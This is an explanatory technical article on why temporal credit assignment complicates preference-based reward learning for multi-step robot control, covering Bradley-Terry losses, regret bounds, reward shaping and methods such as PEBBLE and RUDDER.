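# Why temporal credit assignment makes preference-based losses hard to apply to multi-step continuous control

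## Control tasks, segments and preference losses

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons to train a machine to act. A person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its scores match many such picks. The approach suits goals that are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise. Chatbot developers train on the same kind of comparison between written replies. In robot control, however, each movement being compared consists of dozens or hundreds of separate actions, and the person gives a single verdict on all of them.

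Suppose a robot arm makes two attempts to push a peg sideways into a hole. In the first, it grips the peg off-centre, carries it smoothly across the table and jams it against the rim. In the second, the grip is good, the arm wobbles on the way over, and the peg goes in. A person who watches both videos says the second attempt is better. That answer doesn't show that the grip decided the outcome, rather than the wobble or the smooth carry.

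### States, actions and returns

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 simulated table-top tasks for a single robot arm. It includes a peg task of this kind, which can illustrate the standard terms. Each attempt lasts 500 discrete time steps. The *state* s describes the situation at one step. Here it is a list of 39 numbers, which cover the position of the gripper, how far it is open, where the objects and the goal are, and earlier measurements. The *action* a is what the arm does at that step. It has four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper through space and one for the torque on its fingers. Each can take any value from −1 to 1, so the action is *continuous*, unlike a language model's choice from a finite vocabulary.

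A *policy* π(a | s), usually a neural network, gives a probability distribution over actions a in each state s. The *transition* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It is deterministic if the same state and action always lead to the same next state, as they can in a physics simulator, and stochastic if chance plays a part, as when a real peg slips in one attempt and holds in the next. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory* τ, the full sequence of states and actions. A *segment* σ is a stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory, often 25 to 64 steps long, which is roughly 5 to 13% of an attempt at the peg task.

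Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a *reward* r(s, a), a number for each step, which a programmer has to design. The *return* G is the sum of the rewards from some step onward. Researchers often shrink the later ones with a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

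The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the arm first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's expected result in that state. If the reward is 1 when the peg goes in and 0 at every other step, with no discount, the value of a state is the chance of success from there. If that chance is 0.5 just before the gripper closes, and an off-centre grip cuts it to 0.2, that grip has an advantage of −0.3.

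### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference loss needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short clips of behaviour in order to learn a reward. A model gives each state and action in a segment a per-step score f(s, a), and the score of a segment of k steps is the sum:

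S(σ) = f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(sₖ, aₖ)

The probability that a person prefers segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[S(σ⁺) − S(σ⁻)]))

Equal scores give each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring segment a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

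Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻)

The loss is 0.13 if the person picks the segment with the 2-point lead and 2.13 if they pick the other one. The larger loss makes the next update push much harder to raise the chosen segment's sum and lower the other's. Current work keeps this form. *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, uses the same sum and loss, and counts a tie as half a vote for each segment.

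The formula rests on two assumptions about the judge. The sum has no discount, which implies that the judge is indifferent to when things happen within the clip. The logistic curve implies that the judge almost never errs once two scores are far apart, but people make mistakes on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84.

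### Why people judge segments

People find it hard to judge single actions, although asking about them would avoid having to divide one verdict among many steps. A command like (0.3, −0.1, 0.7, 0.2) means little to a viewer, and its merit depends on what happens afterwards. *PrefO2O* (2026) gives the usual reason for comparing segments, which is that a relative judgment is easier to provide than precise guidance about actions. Sometimes the viewer cannot see the action at all. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their simulated robot tasks because torque is not visible in a video.

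They also measured the effect of clip length. Their contractors saw clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer the average question. On continuous control tasks, comparing single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. That test used labels computed from the true reward, so the gap comes from how little information a one-frame comparison contains, not from rater confusion. With human raters, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Very short clips wasted time because raters needed a while to understand the situation, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Whole trajectories take more effort to judge. The team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than 10 times the human effort.

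*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends comparisons at a single state, arguing that they can be easy to collect and give a richer training signal. Its example is judging one frame of a video game instead of a full video. This is plausible when a single frame shows what the annotator needs to judge. In the peg task, a frame shows where the gripper is but little about whether the grip will hold.

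### Temporal credit assignment

A judgment of a segment doesn't show which of its actions mattered. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards, where *temporal credit assignment* means working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later result. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, asking how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. Late feedback makes this hard because luck and good decisions look alike when only the end result is visible. In longer and more complex tasks, each action also accounts for a smaller part of the outcome.

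In a small illustrative task, the first of several choices alone decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Every action in a successful attempt is optimal, but only the first deserves credit. The advantage reflects this difference. For a policy that chooses at random between two options, the correct first action has an advantage of 0.5 and every later action has an advantage of 0.

There are two classic tools, and both work by improving an estimate of V. The *Monte Carlo* method waits until the attempt is over and moves the estimate for each state toward the return that actually followed, with a small step size α:

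V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

The *bootstrapped* method, also called temporal-difference learning, needs to wait only one step. It moves the estimate toward the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Suppose that in the failed peg attempt the estimated value is 0.5 before the grip, 0.2 from the grip until the peg reaches the hole, and 0 once it has jammed. The return is 0, so the Monte Carlo error (the quantity in brackets) is −0.5 before the grip and −0.2 at every step of the smooth carry. Training the policy on this error would discourage the carry as well as the grip. The bootstrapped error is −0.3 at the grip, 0 throughout the carry and −0.2 at the jam. These errors add up to −0.5, the Monte Carlo error at the start. A textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, proves that the discounted sum of the bootstrapped errors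 always equals the Monte Carlo error, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the attempt. Bootstrapping therefore divides the Monte Carlo error among the steps where the estimated value changed. If the value estimates are correct, the average bootstrapped error after an action equals that action's advantage.

Each tool has a drawback. Monte Carlo errors include the effects of later luck. The same chapter describes a driver who leaves the highway expecting to drive 15 more minutes but needs 23 because of a slow truck. With a step size of one half, the forecast for that exit rises by 4 minutes, although the truck was probably bad luck. Bootstrapping is less sensitive to later luck, but it depends on estimates that are already good. The −0.3 at the grip appears only if V already reflects how often off-centre grips fail, and learning that takes many attempts.

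Both tools also require a stream of rewards. The person who prefers the second peg attempt only ranks the two attempts, without giving a reward for any step or a return for either attempt.

### One reply against many actions

With a language model, one can often avoid the problem by treating the whole reply as one action. The prompt is the state, two replies are two actions from that state, and the preference applies to each reply as a whole. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a preference loss that trains the policy directly without a separate reward model, fits this setup. One can instead treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, which makes a reply a sequence of actions, but the next state is still known exactly because it is the text so far plus the new token.

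In a control task, the effect of an action passes through the physical world before anyone can judge it. A poor grip may not show until the peg meets the rim a hundred steps later, and everything the arm does in between starts from a state the grip created. The two segments being compared also usually start in different states. This was generally true of the clips used by Christiano and colleagues, who did not assume that they could reset the simulation to a state of their choice. They acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. For example, a walking robot may look better in one clip because it was already upright when the clip began.

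### The benchmark tasks

Experiments often use two families of simulated tasks, Meta-World and D4RL, which both run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. Meta-World covers manipulation, such as pressing buttons, opening drawers and handling a peg. D4RL is a collection of recorded data for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without further practice. Its locomotion datasets record three simulated robots, typically for about a million steps each (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). *Uni-RLHF* (2024) says that the one-legged Hopper must jump forward as fast as it can, the two-legged Walker2d must keep its balance at speed, and HalfCheetah must run as far as possible in a fixed time. An action in Walker2d is a set of torques on six hinges, according to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), and an attempt can last 1,000 steps, according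 to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Fu and colleagues point out that fixed data has the benefit of separating credit assignment from exploration, the search for good behaviour.

Results from these benchmarks need careful interpretation. Experimenters often replace the human judge with a program that prefers whichever segment has the higher built-in reward, so the labels depend on how that reward is designed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's rewards had changed without documentation. In one task, the older reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the newer one at 10, and published results had mixed the two. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default offline benchmark, but that its original data depend on unmaintained software. Their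 new locomotion datasets measure scores against stronger experts. On Walker2d, the new expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 means better walking than the same score in older papers.

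## What one comparison says about each step

### Credit within the segment and credit for the future

When a person prefers one peg attempt to another, the preference doesn't show how much each action contributed to the judgment of its segment, or how much it affects what happens later, including after the segment ends. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the problem of later effects, because a reward arrives at every step, even if most rewards are zero. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, the usual stand-in for an action's influence is the expected return that follows it.

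Learning per-step rewards and estimating value are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Suppose only inserting the peg earns a reward, and a 64-step segment contains the grip but ends halfway across the table. A model with perfect per-step rewards gives 0 to every step in this segment, whether the grip is good or bad. The harm from an off-centre grip appears only in the value, which a learner still has to estimate. Conversely, an algorithm with perfect value estimates will train the arm to wobble if the learned reward is higher for wobbling.

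Some methods treat the per-step score as an advantage rather than a reward, so it already includes an action's later effects. But the judge still gives only one verdict on the summed scores, and a sum of advantages can be split across the steps in as many ways as a sum of rewards.

### One preference, three explanations

If the two peg attempts had only five steps each, and a trained model gave the preferred attempt a total score of 3 and the rejected one a total of 1, the difference would be 2 and the loss would again be 0.13. The table shows three ways to reach these totals. In each pair of numbers, the left one is the step's score in the preferred attempt and the right one is the matching step's score in the rejected attempt.

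| Step | Preferred segment | Rejected segment | Even split | Credit to the grip | Credit to the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach | reach | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | central grip | off-centre grip | 0.6 / 0.2 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 3 | lift | lift | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | wobbling carry | smooth carry | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 5 | insertion | jam | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
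| Total | | | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

The loss is 0.13 in all three cases because it depends only on the totals, but the resulting policies would be very different. Suppose the arm can combine either grip with either carry and learns to maximise its total score. If the grip gets the credit, the highest-scoring behaviour is a central grip followed by a smooth carry, which totals 4 and improves on both attempts. If the carry gets the credit, the highest-scoring behaviour is an off-centre grip followed by a wobble, which also totals 4 but will probably jam the peg. If the credit is split evenly, the arm copies the whole preferred attempt, including the wobble.

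Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same ambiguity in *PAWS* with four pairs of five-step segments that have identical totals but very different scores at individual steps. They argue that the ambiguity causes problems when an algorithm trains a model on whole segments and then uses the model's scores one step at a time.

### The same push for every step

One might hope that training would favour the right explanation even though the final loss does not. The gradient shows why a single comparison can't do this. Write D for the total of the preferred segment minus the total of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is then log(1 + e^(−D)), and its derivative with respect to D is −(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. The score of each preferred step enters D once, with a coefficient of 1, and the score of each rejected step enters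 with a coefficient of −1. By the chain rule,

∂loss / ∂f(step in the preferred segment) = −(1 − P)

∂loss / ∂f(step in the rejected segment) = +(1 − P)

At D = 2, 1 − P is 0.12. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes up the score of every step in the preferred segment with a strength of 0.12 and pushes down the score of every step in the rejected one equally hard. The central grip and the wobble get the same push because the formula doesn't depend on what the arm did at each step. Some losses discount later steps within the segment, which multiplies the push by γ raised to the step's position. The push then varies with when the step happened, but still doesn't depend on whether the step helped.

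If a model stores a separate score for each step and starts them all at zero, training raises the preferred steps' scores and lowers the rejected steps' scores by equal amounts. When D reaches 2, every preferred step has a score of 0.2 and every rejected step has −0.2. This is another even split, with totals of 1 and −1 instead of 3 and 1. The even split results from the starting point and the symmetry of the gradient, and the judge has given no evidence for it.

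Pushing every action in an attempt equally can still work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study learners that get only the total reward of each attempt. One option they discuss is REINFORCE, a classic method for improving a policy directly. Its update multiplies the sum of the log-probability gradients of all the actions by the total reward, so every action is weighted by the same number. On average over many attempts, this update points in the right direction, because an irrelevant action turns up about as often in good attempts as in bad ones and its pushes cancel. The cancelling takes many attempts in which the actions vary independently, and a learner with a fixed set of preferences cannot collect new ones. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task when good behaviour is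 hard to find by chance.

### Changes that leave the loss alone

Linear algebra extends the argument from one comparison to a whole dataset. List every distinct pair of state and action in the data, and put their scores into one long vector f. For each comparison i, make a row xᵢ that contains, for each pair, the number of times it occurs in the preferred segment minus the number of times it occurs in the rejected one. The difference in totals is then the product xᵢ · f. Stacking the rows gives a matrix X, and the loss depends on the scores only through Xf. If v is any vector for which Xv = 0, then

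X(f + v) = Xf

and adding v to the scores changes nothing in the loss. Such vectors form the *null space* of X. Moving 3 points from the central grip to the wobble is one example.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to a loss whose per-step scores are log-probabilities of actions under the policy. In one example, a single state offers three actions, and judges compare only the first two, choosing each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three actions then has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy usually takes an action that nobody judged, so the paper adds a penalty that favours actions in the data.

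The null space can be very large. Taranovic and colleagues train on up to 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, which contain 500 × 2 × 64 = 64,000 steps. If no state-action pair occurs twice, X has 500 rows and 64,000 columns, so its null space has at least 63,500 dimensions. The answers carry at most 500 bits, or one bit for every 128 steps. A comparison yields a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one outcome had a probability of 0.88, the answer carries about 0.53 bits on average.

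Some of this freedom is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what an infinite number of comparisons would reveal about a reward. If judges compare whole trajectories from the start, one family of changes remains undetectable among the states that an attempt can reach. It is called *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with the same number for all starting states, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

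r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from a constant that is the same for every attempt, so every optimal policy stays optimal. In the peg task, the added terms could move credit from the insertion back to the grip by giving a higher Φ to states in which the gripper holds the peg centrally. The switch from grip to carry in the table, by contrast, changes the total of a central grip followed by a smooth carry from 4 to 0, and no judge has compared that attempt with any other.

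Skalse and colleagues also prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward exactly for every transition that can occur. These fragments must include single transitions and an empty fragment to compare them with. The proof also needs unlimited data and judges whose errors follow the logistic curve exactly, because the size of a reward difference is inferred from how often judges err. Control datasets usually have a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons between segments of one fixed length, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison. That constant matters if attempts can end early. In Hopper, for example, a positive constant would reward the robot for staying upright longer.

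### When steps recur in many segments

The count of free directions assumed that every step occurs only once, but when steps recur across attempts, further comparisons can separate their scores. Suppose the reach and the lift are identical in both peg attempts, so that they cancel, and ignore the final step. Let g be the score of a central grip minus that of an off-centre one, and let w be the score of a wobbling carry minus that of a smooth one. The original comparison fixes only the sum, g + w = 2. Crediting the grip means g = 3 and w = −1, while crediting the carry means g = −1 and w = 3. If a judge then compares two more attempts, one with each grip and both with the same smooth carry, the carry cancels and the difference in score is g. Judges should choose the central grip 95% of the time if the grip deserves the credit, but only 27% of the time if the carry does, so a few dozen answers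 would be enough to tell which it is.

Efroni and colleagues turn this kind of overlap into an estimator for feedback that gives the total reward of each attempt. For attempt k, they count how often each state-action pair occurs, which gives a vector dₖ. The observed total Vₖ is dₖ · r plus noise, where r is the unknown vector of rewards. They then choose the r that minimises

(d₁ · r − V₁)² + (d₂ · r − V₂)² + …

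plus a small penalty on large rewards. If one attempt contains pair A three times and pair B twice, with a total of 8, and another contains A once and B twice, with a total of 4, then A must be worth 2 and B must be worth 1. The method works when the attempts mix the pairs in enough different ways.

In continuous control, the same state and action almost never recur exactly. A state and an action in Meta-World together have 43 numbers. Dividing each number into ten intervals gives 10⁴³ cells, while the dataset above has only 64,000 steps. Even the experiment with the two grips is idealised, because a smooth carry with a crooked peg starts from a different state than a smooth carry with a straight one.

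A neural network supplies approximate overlap instead. It computes all the scores from one shared set of parameters, so similar inputs tend to get similar scores. The reach in one segment and a slightly different reach in the other push largely the same parameters in opposite directions, so their effects mostly cancel. Central grips in many preferred segments push the same parameters the same way, so their effects add up. If the true reward depends on only a few quantities, such as the distance from the peg to the hole, 500 answers may be enough to learn it. Learning may therefore succeed despite the 500-bit limit, but the rest of the information has to come from assumptions about which steps are alike.

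Those assumptions can also distort the credit. A central grip and an off-centre one may differ by a centimetre in a few of the 43 numbers, while a wobble changes many of them over a long stretch. A network that varies smoothly will pick up the wobble more easily. Correlation is a separate problem. If most of the good attempts came from one operator with an accurate grip but a shaky hand, central grips and wobbles will nearly always occur together. The network can then fit the preferences well by rewarding either one. More recordings from the same operator won't help, because each new comparison constrains only the sum.

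### The price of coarser feedback

Theorists use *cumulative regret* to measure how much missing per-step rewards hurt a learner. It is the shortfall in expected return compared with acting optimally, summed over K attempts. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of attempts quadruples.

Efroni and colleagues prove that a learner who sees only totals can achieve this rate. With S states, A actions, H steps per attempt and known transition probabilities, their regret bound is SAH√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best possible rate with ordinary rewards, even when the transitions are unknown, is H√(SAK). Their bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), or about 7 in a toy task with 9 states and 5 actions. The algorithm that achieves it is very slow to compute. A practical version, which explores by adding random noise to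 its reward estimates, has a bound that is larger by another factor of √(SA). These guarantees apply only to finite tasks, because the bounds become infinite when S and A do.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ask whether finer feedback helps. They divide each attempt into m equal segments and study two kinds of feedback, given at the end of each segment, that behave very differently. *Sum feedback* is the segment's total reward plus noise. *Binary feedback* is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the total reward.

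With sum feedback and known transitions, the regret bound is SA√(HK), and the number of segments, m, appears only inside a logarithm. The lower bound, √(SAHK), doesn't contain m either. To the order of these bounds, a separate reward for every step is no better than one total for the whole attempt. A variant of the task from the binary lower-bound proof shows why. One early choice decides whether each of 100 steps gives a reward of 0.5 or 0.45, so the total is either 50 or 45. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the ratio of gap to noise is 0.5. If the attempt is split into 20 segments, the gap in each is 0.25 and the noise is 2.24, a ratio of 0.11. Combining the 20 observations multiplies that ratio by √20, which gives 0.5 again.

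With binary feedback, the regret bound contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward a step can have. A lower bound with nearly the same exponential shows that no algorithm can avoid it. In the example with 100 steps, a thumbs up for the whole attempt is practically certain with a total of 50 and with a total of 45, so the answer carries no usable information about the early choice. With 20 segments, the totals are 2.5 and 2.25, and the chances of a thumbs up are 92.4% and 90.5%. A learner can detect that difference with enough attempts. For these numbers the factor falls from about 72 billion at m = 1 to 3.5 at m = 20.

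Simulations by Du and colleagues agree with the theory. With 100 steps per attempt and r_max = 0.5, reducing m from 20 to 1 made regret grow very rapidly under binary feedback but hardly changed it under sum feedback. The tasks were tiny, with nine states for binary feedback and three for sum feedback.

A comparison also has a binary answer, but the exponential result does not carry over directly because a preference depends on the difference between two totals, whereas a thumbs up depends on one. Judges comparing totals of 50 and 45 would choose the better attempt 99.3% of the time, so a comparison can distinguish these attempts when separate ratings fail to. The flat part of the logistic curve becomes a problem when the two segments differ greatly in quality. If their totals differ by 10, lowering one step's reward by 0.5 changes the probability of the answer by about 3 in 100,000. Longer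 segments make such large differences more likely, provided that judges respond to a unit of reward the same way regardless of segment length.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to large or continuous state spaces. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, and that the transitions have a similar linear form. All steps then share d unknown weights, so the same state and action no longer have to recur exactly, and the bound for sum feedback becomes d√(HK). The exponential factor for binary feedback remains. In their analysis, letting the learner choose where to cut each attempt, based on the features, gives no substantial gain over equal segments. The result does not fully cover robot control, because it still requires a finite set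 of actions and someone who knows the right features in advance. A neural network must learn those features from the same few preferences.

All of these learners can choose what to try next. With a fixed dataset, the main issue is *coverage*, or how often the data contain what a new policy would do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the strongest argument that missing per-step labels need not be a serious handicap. They fit per-step rewards to the totals of recorded trajectories and bound the error in the predicted return of any policy. The bound grows with H^(3/2), where H is the length of the task, so doubling H multiplies the number of trajectories needed for the same guarantee by eight. The bound also depends on how many reward functions the model could represent and on the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state-action pair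 and how often that pair appears in the data. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences. The rewards may still be wrong at individual steps, because the proof only requires that the errors cancel in the average return of each policy.

The condition is strict. If every central grip in the data comes with a wobble, the data contain no smooth carry from a central grip. The ratio is then infinite for the desired policy, and the guarantee no longer holds. The simplest form of the theorem also requires good coverage for every policy the algorithm might choose, not just the best one.

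Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reach a less favourable conclusion from weaker assumptions. They require the data to cover only one target policy, and they allow the judge's reward to depend on the whole trajectory instead of being a sum over steps. They prove that covering each state-action pair is then not enough, and that the data must in effect cover the target policy's whole trajectories. Ordinary offline learning needs only the step-by-step coverage, so *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the preference problem strictly harder. The difference between the two requirements can be large. If the target policy always takes an action that the recorded policy took 90% of the time, and earlier actions don't affect later states, the target policy is about 1.1 times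 as likely to take that action at each step, but about 850 times as likely to take it at all 64 steps of a sequence.

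## Learning a reward for each step, then using reinforcement learning

Most work on control from preferences trains in two stages. First, a neural network learns a reward for each step, so that the rewards summed over each segment predict the judges' choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward, as it would a reward written by a programmer. Only the first stage needs human judgments. The network can then score millions more steps with little computation, so the policy can practise far more than anyone could watch.

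Fitting the reward handles one part of the credit problem by dividing each judgment among the steps of a segment. Reinforcement learning handles another by estimating how an action affects later rewards, including those that arrive after the segment ends. In the peg task, bootstrapping can pass the value of an insertion back through the carry to the grip, even if no judged segment contains both the grip and the insertion.

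### Early results with simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at once. As the policy trained, judges compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward network was trained on all their answers so far. On eight simulated robot tasks, the clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The reward was the average output of three small networks trained on different samples of the answers, and judges compared the pairs of clips for which the three networks' predictions varied most.

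With 700 human answers per task, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable and each human-labelled curve comes from a single run. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers computed from the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than computed ones, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer an upright robot. The method also worked for behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. For example, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

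With 1,400 computed answers, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than policies trained on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the network gives positive rewards to behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. If so, the learned reward already gave earlier steps some credit for later rewards before reinforcement learning used it.

The written instructions told judges to base their decisions only on events they saw in the clip. This suits a two-stage method because the reward model is meant to capture the sum of what happened in the clip, while reinforcement learning accounts for what happens next. A judge who follows the instructions will not mark down an off-centre grip if the clip ends before the jam.

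*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to reduce the number of human labels needed. First, the robot explores before anyone judges its behavior, earning a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips people judge show varied movements instead of random twitching. Second, it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as from new attempts. Whenever the reward network changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step so that value estimates aren't based on outdated rewards.

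PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks, using 1,400 comparisons judged by a program that knew that reward. The team's own version of the 2017 method used up to 2,100 comparisons and still fell short of the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons of one-second clips, judged by the researchers. Human judges also improved on the benchmark's written reward for a two-legged walker, which gave top scores to a robot that used only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the robot learned a gait that used both.

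### Why a wrong reward can be harmless

A few hundred comparisons cannot determine the reward of every step, yet these policies were good. This is partly because a network gives similar steps similar rewards, and partly because many different rewards have the same best policy. For example, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, does not change the best policy.

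The proof is short. Take any trajectory that starts in state s, and let Φ be 0 wherever attempts end. The discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s)

because every later Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The new Q-value is therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the actions keep their order and their advantages.

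Shaping can make learning easier. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an insertion and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and Φ is the chance of success, which is 0.5 before the grip, 0.8 after a central grip and 0.2 after an off-centre one. The shaped reward is then +0.3 for a central grip and −0.3 for an off-centre one. A later insertion adds 0.2 in the first case, and a later jam subtracts 0.2 in the second. The policy gets feedback on its grip immediately instead of a hundred steps later. A learned reward can therefore look quite different from the true one and still be as good or better for training the policy.

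### Where that argument fails

The argument covers only errors that have the form of shaping, and preference training can produce other errors. Over an undiscounted segment, the shaping terms sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Segments start and end in different states, so shaping usually changes the loss even though it doesn't change the best policy. Many other errors change the best policy without changing the loss, such as moving credit from the grip to the wobble when the two always occur together.

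An undetectable constant in the learned reward is harmful when attempts can end early, but this error is easy to prevent. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and made every attempt equally long by replacing early endings, such as a fall, with a penalty. When all attempts are the same length, a constant adds the same amount to each one.

Errors that depend on the state are harder to deal with, because reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well and so tends to find steps with inflated rewards. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2025) illustrates this with a six-state task. An attempt starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4 and ends in 5 or 6. The data contain four attempts, and joining parts of two of them gives a possible fifth.

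| Attempt | In the data | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 3 | 4.5 |

The learned totals rank all four recorded attempts correctly, so the reward model predicts every preference. But it gives 3 for the move from state 4 to state 5, where the true reward is 2, and 1.5 for the move from state 1 to state 4, where the true reward is 1. Starting from state 1, an algorithm that maximizes the learned rewards therefore picks the unrecorded attempt through state 4, with a learned total of 4.5, over the better one through state 3. The unrecorded attempt joins parts of different recorded attempts, which is also how reinforcement learning improves on its data. For example, it could combine a central grip from one attempt with a smooth carry from another.

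One more comparison, between the fifth attempt and the attempt through state 3, would expose the error. This is why it helps to collect labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, results were poor because the policy moved on to behaviour that the labels didn't cover. In Pong, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. With a fixed dataset, nobody can label new behaviour, so where the reward is initially placed matters more.

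### Dividing up a known return

Several methods try to assign reward to the right steps within a segment or attempt. Some of their ideas come from reinforcement learning problems where the return is known but arrives as a single number at the end of each attempt.

*RUDDER*, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network with memory to predict the final return from the steps so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction. If the predicted chance of inserting the peg falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at the grip, the grip gets −0.3, and a smooth carry that leaves the prediction unchanged gets 0. The rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so their total is correct if the predictions are accurate.

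*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes RUDDER as a special case of its approach. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to produce one reward per step. The loss is the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the actual return. Each reward can depend on earlier and current steps but not on future ones. If the sum differs from the return, the algorithm applies the difference equally to all actions in the attempt, which keeps the average update correct even when the model divides the return poorly among the steps.

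The method was tested on five simulated locomotion tasks, with all rewards withheld until the end of each attempt. The baseline was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trained on the same late returns. After 5 million steps, the method's average return was 1,462 on Hopper, compared with 437 for PPO. It was 3,217 compared with 266 on Walker2d, and 2,209 compared with 516 on a simulated humanoid. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, the method reached about 83,000 and PPO 45,000, but a simple search method that ignores individual steps had scored about 96,000.

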